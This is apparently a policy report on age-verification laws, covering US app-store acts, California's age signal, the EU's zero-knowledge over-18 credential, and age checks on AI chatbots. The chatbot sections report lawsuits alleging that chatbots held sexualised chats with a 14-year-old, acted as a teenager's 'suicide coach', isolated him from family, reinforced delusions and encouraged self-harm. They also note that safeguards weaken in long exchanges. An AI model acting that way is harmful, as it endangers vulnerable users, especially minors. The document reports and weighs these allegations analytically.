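Meta began calling for this arrangement in November 2023, arguing that parents should be able to approve a teenager's apps in one place. The arrangement would also have Apple and Google carry out the check and Meta receive the result. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance. Route Fifty's *Louisiana becomes third state to pass app store accountability law* (2025) describes the alliance as a conservative child advocacy group supporting such laws in several states.

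Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the governor of Texas to try to stop the bill. Google accused Meta of offloading its responsibilities, and objected that developers who don't need children's ages, such as the maker of a weather app, would receive them. Biometric Update's *Louisiana sees age assurance legislation battle between big social, big app store* describes the same split over Louisiana's bill. The lobbying shows that each company wanted another to bear the duty. It is weak evidence that Meta wanted people's identities, since Facebook already tells users to use their real names.

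The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Meta, Apple and Google, sued both Texas and Utah. CCIA (2026) objected that every present and future account holder in Utah would have to go through an invasive check. A student group sued Texas separately. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked the Texas law days before it was due to take effect, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED* reports. He compared the law to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a child could buy a book.

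The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, suspended that block on 28 May 2026 and explained why a week later in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). It reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because the user provides personal data in return and accepts a contract. American courts let governments regulate such proposals more freely than other speech. The judges therefore applied intermediate scrutiny at most, and thought Texas would probably win.

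This argument reaches further than the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on pornography sites because it applies whatever the app contains. Downloading a newspaper's app, for example, is also a commercial transaction. But the California video-game law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Brown* also regulated sales, and the Fifth Circuit did not mention that case in its order. Texas can reply that California singled out games for their content, while its own law treats nearly all apps alike. The state weakened that reply by telling a lower court that legislators wanted to keep minors from seeing "harmful" material, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) reports.

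On 6 July 2026 the Supreme Court, without giving reasons, let Texas keep enforcing the law during the litigation. *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (Swift, 2026) reports that the appeals judges debated at a hearing on 4 August whether an app store is more like a bookshop or a shopping mall. They appeared to be considering sending the case back to the trial judge.

CCIA dropped its Utah case on 21 April, after the state confirmed that no official could enforce the law. Only private plaintiffs can, so the industry has no official to sue in advance, as with Louisiana's first pornography law. The sponsor, Senator Todd Weiler, told Deseret News (2026) that companies were "terrified of the private right of action". He is relying on that fear to make them comply, and it could also lead an app store to demand stronger proof of age than the law requires.

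*Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, sets out who can enforce the first three laws. Alabama has since passed a fourth.

| State | Start | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force since 28 May 2026, while the appeal continues | Attorney general; private lawsuits through consumer law |
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general can make rules on how stores check age |
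| Utah | 6 May 2027 | Private lawsuits only |
| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | Attorney general only |

Louisiana also removed an exemption for apps that connect people to emergency services or a crisis hotline. Alston & Bird's *Louisiana delays app store accountability effective date to July 2027* suggests that legislators feared a court would treat the exemption as regulation of content. Without it, a teenager may need a parent's permission to install a crisis app.

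A single check at the app store reduces the number of companies that handle proof of age, but it can increase the number of people who have to provide it. Suppose a state has a million app-store customers, and 300,000 of them each use three services that must check age. Separate checks would mean 900,000 checks on those 300,000 people, while a store would check all million customers once, though most of them use nothing restricted. The store check would also tie each child's account to a particular adult. It would not cover pornography watched in a browser, so some people would face another check anyway. Once stores hold an age category for every customer, a legislature could attach new restrictions to it without setting up another check.

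### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and accepts a declared age. Google and Meta both supported it, although they were on opposite sides of the app-store dispute. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the text as amended in September 2026.

Suppose a mother in Fresno buys her 12-year-old son a tablet that January:

1. While she sets up the account, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of the tablet's main user. She types it in, and nobody asks for proof.
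2. The operating system converts her answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. Her son downloads and opens a game. The game's developer has to request his bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. The developer receives the signal "under 13", without a name or birth date.
5. The law now treats the developer as having "actual knowledge" that the boy is under 13, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal. That knowledge also applies on the developer's website if he logs in there from the tablet.

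California's signal thus removes companies' incentive under the federal children's privacy law not to ask users their age. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. A developer that negligently failed to request signals for 10,000 children could face a penalty of $25 million.

The Act does not specify what developers must do once they know a user's age, as the law firm Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* explains. Those duties come from other laws. The Act also bars anyone from requesting a signal unless the Act itself "or any other applicable law" requires it. Legislators can therefore use the signal for new purposes, including rules for chatbots, by passing laws that require it.

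California comes close to naming a method that requires no identification and promising not to punish companies that use it. A developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable if the signal is wrong. But a developer with "clear and convincing" information that the signal is wrong must rely on that information instead, and it is unclear how far the protection extends to lawsuits under other laws. If companies still ask Californians for documents after January 2027, fear of liability under this Act will be a weaker explanation than it was under the pornography laws.

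The system works best when a parent sets up a young child's device. A 15-year-old who sets up his own phone can claim to be 30, and every app will then receive a signal that he is an adult.

Shared devices cause a different problem, because a family television's main user may be an adult even when a nine-year-old is watching. Governor Gavin Newsom asked legislators to address this when he signed the original Act. Under the amendment, if a parent has told a streaming service that a profile belongs to a nine-year-old, the service must rely on that information rather than on the television's signal.

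The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, wanted developers to be able to tell app stores to keep minors out altogether. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) rejected this, reasoning that any developer who found the rules for minors inconvenient could then exclude minors. Utah and Louisiana allow such requests from developers.

The original Act was hard to apply to open-source operating systems, because anyone may copy and change their code. Linux, the best known, comes in many versions, some made by volunteers. A user who disliked the age question could remove it and share the result. Tom's Hardware's *California moves to exempt Linux from its upcoming age verification law* describes months of protest. Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who wrote the Act, then proposed exempting anyone who distributes a system under a licence that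 lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. The amendment passed 39–0 in the Senate and 69–0 in the Assembly, according to CyberInsider (2026), and Newsom signed it on 10 September. The Act may still cover SteamOS, a Linux-based gaming system, because SteamOS comes with a proprietary shop, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *California May Exempt Linux from Its Age-Verification Law*.

A teenager can therefore install Linux and send no signal. To prevent that, California would have had to control what software people run on their own computers.

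Earlier drafts of the amendment would also have required browsers to pass the signal to websites. Legislators proposed this extension before the original system had started. EFF objected that it would extend the collection of ages across the web, and the signed text omits the browser duties. A later amendment could replace the declared age with a verified one, but the Act currently requires less from adults than any of the app-store laws do.

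Germany has regulated operating systems without creating an age signal. Lueks and colleagues describe a reform that requires the makers of operating systems and app markets to build in parental controls.

### The EU's over-18 credential

The European app relies on official documents but is designed to keep them from websites. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced it on 15 April 2026. Two weeks later, the Commission's *Commission urges fast rollout age verification app* (2026) called on member states to adopt the design. They can adapt it and build it into the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a broader app for official documents that the EU plans to introduce by the end of 2026. France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the age check within their national wallets, according to the Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*.

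Suppose Sofia, who is 30 and lives in Athens, wants an over-18 credential:

1. She scans her passport or identity card and records a video selfie. The app compares her face with the document on the phone itself, as Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* explains. She could instead use a banking app that holds her birth date, or visit a service counter.
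2. Her phone creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key that others can use to check its signatures.
3. An issuer, such as a government agency, digitally signs a statement that the holder of this public key is over 18.
4. The app stores the signed statement, which is the credential.

When she visits a website with an age limit, the app presents the credential as follows:

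1. The website asks whether she is over 18 and sends a random number that it will never use again.
2. Sofia approves the request.
3. Her phone signs the random number with its private key. This prevents anyone from copying an old answer and using it again.
4. The app produces a zero-knowledge proof of two facts: a trusted issuer has certified the holder of some phone as over 18, and that same phone has just signed the website's number.
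5. The website checks the proof and lets her in.

The app could send the website the credential, which need not contain the user's name. But the public key and the issuer's signature are unique to that credential, so two websites could compare them and recognise the same user. An issuer that had kept a copy could help them identify the user. The issuer could partly fix this by providing a batch of single-use credentials. Websites would then have nothing to compare, but the issuer could still recognise each credential.

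| Stage | What the issuer learns | What the wallet app holds | What the website learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing | Evidence of Sofia's age, and usually who she is | Document details, her selfie and the credential | Nothing |
| Presenting with a zero-knowledge proof | Nothing | Which website asked | That a trusted issuer has certified the visitor as over 18 |
| Presenting the plain credential | Nothing at the time, but it could later identify her from the website's records | Which website asked | The same, plus numbers that can link her visits |

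In 1989 the German cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a scheme that lets someone prove they know a secret without revealing it. Suppose everyone knows that 2 raised to a secret power leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, and Sofia knows that the power is 7. She picks a random number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵ divided by 23, which is 9. The website replies with a random challenge, 3. She calculates 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, she sends only the remainder of 26 divided by 11, which is 4. The website then checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23, which is 16 in both cases.

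The random 5 hides the 7, because every possible answer is equally likely whatever the secret is. An impostor could prepare a correct answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trial and error, but real systems use numbers too large for searching or guessing to be feasible.

The wallet has to prove something more complicated, that a hidden signature is genuine. An EU specification from January 2026, which *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites, uses arithmetic circuits, which break the signature check into a long series of additions and multiplications. The proof shows that each one is correct without revealing the hidden numbers.

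In April the Android app was ready for these proofs but the iPhone version was not. In August the Commission made them mandatory, with the plain credential as a fallback. People's privacy will therefore depend partly on how often their phones and the websites they visit use the fallback.

### Flaws, and what cryptography cannot fix

Within hours of the app's release, security researchers reported flaws that could expose biometric data and let users bypass the check, according to CyberInsider's *EU's official age verification app found exposing sensitive user data*. Such flaws can exist even if the cryptography is sound, because proof that the issuer signed a credential is weak evidence of age if someone manipulated the app to obtain it. The Commission's August revision requires a check for tampering with the app when a credential is issued.

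Checking whether a credential has been cancelled can also undermine privacy. If a thief steals Sofia's phone, the issuer may need to cancel her credential, and websites need a way to find out. *ShadowPath* (2026) warns that websites can link her visits if every check reveals the same position on a list of credentials. EU law requires wallets to prevent such linking where a service does not need to identify the user. *ShadowPath* proposes that the wallet look up the credential's entry itself and prove that the credential is still valid without revealing the entry's position.

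Some critics think fixing bugs in the EU's age verification app would not solve the problem. The researcher Paul Moore told TechRadar, for *The EU's age verification app has a privacy problem*, that the concept would fail even with a perfect app. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, called the objections "much more fundamental" than a bug.

One such objection is that people can lend their credentials. The proof shows that a phone holds a valid credential, but not who is holding the phone, so a 17-year-old can borrow his sister's. Lavermicocca and colleagues point out that research on age checks typically overlooks the sharing and resale of credentials. An adult could use one phone to answer age requests for thousands of strangers. With plain credentials, websites that compared records would see the same numbers repeatedly. A zero-knowledge proof hides those numbers, so each use looks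 like a different adult. This protects Sofia from tracking, but it also makes people who sell access harder to detect.

A face scan at every visit would make it harder to lend someone else a proof of age, but would further reduce privacy. Germany already requires secure authentication at each visit for hardcore pornography.

The credential also requires a suitable smartphone, and its check for tampering may exclude people who run modified software. Apple and Google control the operating systems on most phones, so a public system for proving age depends on two private companies. Lueks and colleagues list this kind of reliance on platforms as a possible side effect of age checks.

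Cryptography cannot help someone who has no accepted record of their age. According to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Age Verification Fix Creates More Problems Than It Solves*, users may be able to get a code from a bank or school instead of scanning a document. But banks usually ask for identity documents before opening an account, so the bank route often requires the same papers.

For people who have the right phone and documents, an age-only credential reveals much less than uploading a passport to each website. The broader identity wallet is easier to use for other purposes because it can also hold a person's name and other official details. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that organisations requesting this information will have to register, so that users can see who is asking. Users must also approve each request. But approval offers little protection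 if a law makes the information a condition of entry.

### Britain's digital ID

In September 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital ID that people would keep on their phones and would have to use to prove their right to work. The stated aim at first was to combat illegal working, not to protect children. Nearly three million people signed a petition against the scheme, and in January 2026 the government dropped the plan to make it compulsory for work checks.

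British rules already allow age checks through digital identity wallets. A website could therefore come to rely on an ID designed for employers, much as South Korea's gaming curfew relied on national identity numbers.

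## How harm to teenagers brought age checks to AI chatbots, 2024–2026

Most social media laws concern what other people post and how a platform recommends it. A chatbot writes its own side of the conversation, can remember what the user has told it and answers at any hour. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, let people talk to AI companions based on real or fictional characters. Lawsuits against that company, and later against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made chatbots a child-safety issue in about two years.

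### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that one chatbot held sexualised conversations with him and did not direct him to a helpline when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this case and several others (Nolan 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). They did not admit liability or disclose the terms, and no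 jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, citing legal and regulatory difficulties, among others (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach" and had systematically isolated him from his family. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having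 suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also pointed to its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's permission, although the company did not check whether they had permission.

Both accounts could be true. A chatbot could recommend a helpline 100 times and still make matters worse in the rest of the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

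The Raine case is now part of a coordinated group of lawsuits in San Francisco, which had grown to 33 by December 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains that a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would spare the company the stricter rules of product liability. One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, three months after OpenAI began predicting users' ages. The case may show whether that system had recognised him as a minor.

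An age check alone would not have kept Setzer or Raine out, because Character.AI accepted Americans from the age of 13, as ChatGPT did with a parent's permission. Their cases support making chatbots treat teenagers more carefully, and support age checks only as a way to identify teenagers. Many of the other lawsuits concern adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight early cases against OpenAI from a court motion. Only two involved minors, and three of the five people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. Safeguards for all users would cover adults as well.

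### The federal inquiry and the states' lawsuits

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta, Snap and xAI, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from users' engagement and how they enforce their own age limits. The FTC issued these orders under its power to study industries, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Garcia and Raine's father testified before a Senate committee a few days later.

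On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, four months after Florida sued. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The lawsuits rely mainly on consumer protection law, which states had already used against Meta. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

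The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was giving dangerous medical advice, reinforcing delusions and encouraging some users to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI had been predicting users' ages for nine months when the states made this claim, so a company that already infers ages can still be accused of doing too little, although the allegation may also cover earlier years.

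OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it already offers parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. A small group could still be spending hours a day on it, and the lawsuits are about heavy users.

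The states sued OpenAI over harm to children, but some of their demands reflect broader worries about AI. These include limits on developing self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Iowa also complains about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. None of these demands requires users to identify themselves.

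### What the research can show

The most quoted figure on teenagers' use of AI companions comes from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group that also campaigns for chatbot laws. Of the 1,060 teenagers surveyed, aged 13 to 17, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The survey counted general chatbots such as ChatGPT if teenagers used them as companions. Later that year, the Pew Research Center asked about particular products and found that 59% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT and only 9% had used Character.AI. In another Pew report, 12% said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Using chatbots for companionship is common enough to matter, but the 72% who have tried it is a poor estimate of how many teenagers have an AI friend.

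Chat logs in a lawsuit can show what a chatbot wrote to a teenager, but not what would have happened without it. A service with hundreds of millions of users will inevitably have some who are already in danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them, but it shows how many people at risk its answers could affect.

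A team led by the research institute RAND asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots usually refused the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on those of intermediate risk. As Fortune (2025) notes, the study did not include the long conversations that young people have with AI companions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and judged 53% of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses harmful. The group chose prompts likely to draw harmful responses, so this isn't the rate a typical teenager would encounter.

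Experiments offer better evidence of cause and effect, but the main ones studied adults. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. A four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation. These differences had small and mixed effects. The participants who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to spend, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

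There is experimental evidence that companion chatbots benefit adults in the short term, heavy use is correlated with loneliness, and there are serious allegations of harm to individual teenagers. Nobody has shown how often the chatbots harm teenagers overall. Lawmakers can reasonably act before that evidence exists, because the alleged harm is irreversible, but without it, it is hard to judge how much intrusion on other users a rule would justify.

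### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

The two companies that faced the most prominent lawsuits introduced age checks before any American law required them to. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. California had enacted a chatbot law two weeks earlier, but it did not require companies to exclude minors. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced the GUARD Act, a bill that would require companies to do so.

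Character.AI said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. To exclude them, it introduced a system that assigned users to age brackets, and an outside company checked some users' ages. Nolan writes that the change may also protect Character.AI from further legal action, which fits the idea that liability leads companies to check ages. The families' lawyers doubted that the policy would work. They also worried about teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on a companion and would lose it suddenly.

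### How ChatGPT predicts a user's age

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's plan in September 2025, on the day of the Senate hearing. He said OpenAI would give users the under-18 version of ChatGPT when it was unsure of their age, and might ask for identity documents in some cases or countries. Altman called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought it worthwhile. OpenAI also planned to contact the parents of a teenager who seemed suicidal, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents in an emergency, which would require knowing more than the user's age.

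OpenAI also had a commercial reason to distinguish adults from minors. In October, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, but the company later postponed the plan.

The age prediction system started in January 2026. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes how it now works. Suppose Maya, a 24-year-old nurse, uses ChatGPT late at night to revise for an exam:

1. The system examines signals from her account, such as the general topics she discusses, the times of day she is active, how she uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It does this even if she gave her birth date when she signed up.
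2. If it predicts that she may be under 18, OpenAI moves her to ChatGPT for Teens and emails her. TestingCatalog adds that the system also chooses the safer version when it is not confident.
3. Her account stays open and shows no advertisements, but ChatGPT limits material such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play and advice on unhealthy dieting.
4. She can accept this or appeal through Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. The document must show her name, birth date and photograph, though she may cover its number.
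5. Persona tells OpenAI her birth date or estimated age, and deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI does not receive the images.
6. If she passes, OpenAI restores the adult version and stops predicting her age.

This is less intrusive than asking everyone for a passport, since most adults will never have to appeal and those who do can often use a selfie. But Discord dropped Persona because Persona's face scans did not stay on the user's phone. Biometric Update also criticises OpenAI for describing the appeal as fast and simple without plainly calling it biometric age verification.

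Little is known about how often the system is wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it is "not perfect", and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) says YouTube's similar system has also misclassified many adults as minors. Neither report gives a rate. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, which would give them the adult version.

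Errors can also accumulate, because OpenAI revises its predictions over time. If the system reassessed every adult four times a year and wrongly flagged 1% of them each time, about 11% would be flagged at least once within three years, assuming the errors were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, since the system would tend to wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as students and teachers who often discuss schoolwork.

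Age prediction continues for as long as someone has an unverified account, whereas a face scan takes a few seconds. The prediction has to cover adults too, because OpenAI does not know in advance which users are children. Chatbot conversations can be more revealing than a viewing history, because people ask about illnesses, debts and relationships. OpenAI already stores much of this information to provide the service, but now also uses it to classify users by age.

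Users can email OpenAI to object to this use of their data. An adult who dislikes having software assess their behaviour can stop it more directly by giving Persona a selfie or a document for verification, although this option is not available to every account.

### Child safety and the fight over state AI laws

While companies were adding these checks, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who co-sponsored KOSA, negotiated a shorter ban with an exception for children's online safety, then decided the exception was too weak and led the effort to remove the ban. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

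President Trump tried another way to curb state AI laws in December 2025. His executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules. The order said that this draft should not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres or governments' own use of AI, but it made no such exception for the lawsuits. Even so, state legislators could see that child safety laws were the kind of AI law the White House would find politically hardest to attack.

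Utah, New York, Maine and California had all passed chatbot laws earlier in 2025, so the interest in chatbots predates that signal. The first three laws did not focus on children. They required chatbots, for example, to disclose that they aren't human, or to respond to signs of suicide whatever the user's age. New York's next chatbot law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026, applies only to users under 18. That shift is consistent with child protection having become the safer basis for legislation, but the deaths and lawsuits could explain it equally well.

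The number of bills also suggests a more modest effect. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in 2026, not all of them about children. States had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills of all kinds in 2025. If they introduced at least as many in 2026, the chatbot bills were less than a tenth of the total. States also continued to regulate catastrophic risks and employers' use of AI (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

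In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican AI bill, even though the bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for protecting children as well as the public. Child safety seems to have protected state bills from White House opposition more when it was the main subject than when legislators attached it to broader AI rules.

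Legislators talk about harm to children and about holding companies to account. In Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, Representative Blake Moore, a sponsor of the GUARD Act, says parents should ground children's development in "real-world interactions", and Senator Mark Warner says chatbots endanger children's mental and physical health. Neither mentions identifying users as an aim, but critics infer that aim from the bill's effects. Jibran Ludwig of the campaign group Fight for the Future called the bill "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks" because it would require age verification for everyone who uses a chatbot. Sponsors would be unlikely to announce a hidden aim, so its absence from their statements is weak evidence, but the critics quoted in the article offer no evidence of intent either.

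### OpenAI and Common Sense Media in California

Common Sense Media sponsored a California bill in 2025 that would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, sexual conversations or other listed harms. Industry groups opposed it. According to the advocacy group Tech Oversight California, technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against this and similar measures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, fearing that its broad terms could amount to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots.

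Common Sense Media then proposed a California ballot measure with stricter rules. OpenAI filed a rival measure in December, and on 9 January 2026 the two merged their proposals. The joint measure would have required companies to estimate whether users were under 18 and to protect those who were, even if they had claimed to be adults. It also included parental controls, independent safety audits and limits on advertising to children. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign. Other child-safety groups objected that the measure would make it harder for families to hold companies responsible in court.

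OpenAI began introducing age prediction 11 days after the merger, so it was asking the state to require something it had already built. Smaller competitors would have had to develop or buy a similar system. OpenAI may also have wanted a clear standard to cite in lawsuits like the Raines', or a milder law than the one its critics were seeking. Its October answer to the eight states similarly called for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". These are ordinary commercial motives, and they did not lead OpenAI to ask for a rule favouring identity documents.

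The two organisations later took their effort to the legislature instead of the voters. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children and submit to independent audits, as the joint proposal would have.

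## What the chatbot laws require of adults and children

Twelve American states had passed some form of chatbot law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Many of the state laws protect minors only once a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*. Suppose Elena, who is 45, opens a general-purpose chatbot in her browser without an account. She wants to talk about her divorce tonight and continue tomorrow without giving her name. Many of the state laws would require nothing of her.

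Newer laws and bills take one of three approaches. Some exclude minors, so adults must prove their age before they can use the chatbot. Some require companies to give every user a child's protections unless they check ages. Others let people use the chatbot without an age check but withhold certain features until they pass one.

### The GUARD Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and it now has two versions. Hawley's 2026 amendment, the US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), requires age checks only for AI companions. The US House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026), in a print dated 28 April, keeps the older wording, which requires age checks for almost every chatbot.

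| | House text | Narrower Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account and an age check | Users of almost any chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Proofs of age it names | Government ID | Government ID or other documented identification; bank, operating-system or app-store records based on identification |
| Other methods | Any that are commercially reasonable, reliable and accurate | Any that are commercially reasonable |
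| If a company uses several methods | Every user must go through all of them | One may be enough |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Both versions bar under-18s from AI companions, even with a parent's permission. Under the House rule on using several methods, a company that wanted to offer a face scan as an alternative to a passport would apparently have to put every user through both.

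If her chatbot counted as a companion under the Senate text, Elena would have to do the following:

1. She opens an account, because the company may not let anyone use a companion without one.
2. She proves that she is an adult. Typing in a birth date is not enough.
3. She proves it again from time to time. The bill does not set an interval.

The company would freeze any existing account on the day the Act took effect, 180 days after enactment, and restore it once the user passed the age check.

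Records from a bank, operating system or app store count among the proofs of age that the bill names only if the age in them comes from identification the user once gave that company. California's age signal would not qualify, because it relies on an age that the user or a parent typed in. EFF objects that the accepted methods are still tied to people's real-world identities. That is true of all the named methods, but the bill also accepts any other commercially reasonable method, which could include a face scan. A company that risks $250,000 per violation may still prefer a method that the bill names.

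The Senate text requires companies to collect as little of this evidence as possible and bars them from selling or sharing it. But they may keep it for as long as they reasonably need it to "maintain compliance", and a company that has to recheck its users could argue that this means years.

Some criticism of the GUARD Act applies only to the House version, which is broader than the Senate's. *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, attacks age checks for every chatbot user, notices every 30 minutes and fines of $100,000, which are in the House text but not the Senate's. Fight for the Future's "Trojan horse" charge also fits only the House version, because it concerned age verification for everyone who uses a chatbot. The Reason Foundation overstates the risk when it predicts a national identity database of chatbot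 users, since under either version companies and their vendors would hold separate records and could not share them.

EFF had warned that the earlier version of the bill could stop a teenager from asking a homework tool about algebra or returning a purchase through a customer-service chat. It now accepts that the Senate text addresses some of its broadest concerns.

### California's choice between checking and protecting

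California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and does not require users to prove their age or identity. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and try to prevent sexually explicit content. FPF's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that what a company "knows" may depend on what information it collects, so a company that asks fewer questions could have fewer duties.

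SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, removes that advantage. Under the text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces, a company must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The protections start on 1 July 2027, but the duty to choose appears to start on 1 January.

Suppose the company decides to determine ages. If Elena used its phone app, it would receive a signal based on the age she entered when she set up the phone. Her browser sends no such signal, so the company must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, SB 976, and "reasonably" determine that she is not a minor. According to Eichen and Leong, the draft regulations for that law accept facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration. Elena may have to scan her face to use a chatbot on the web that she could use on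 her phone without proving her age. She might avoid the scan by logging in with an account she also uses in the app, but then she would no longer be using the chatbot anonymously.

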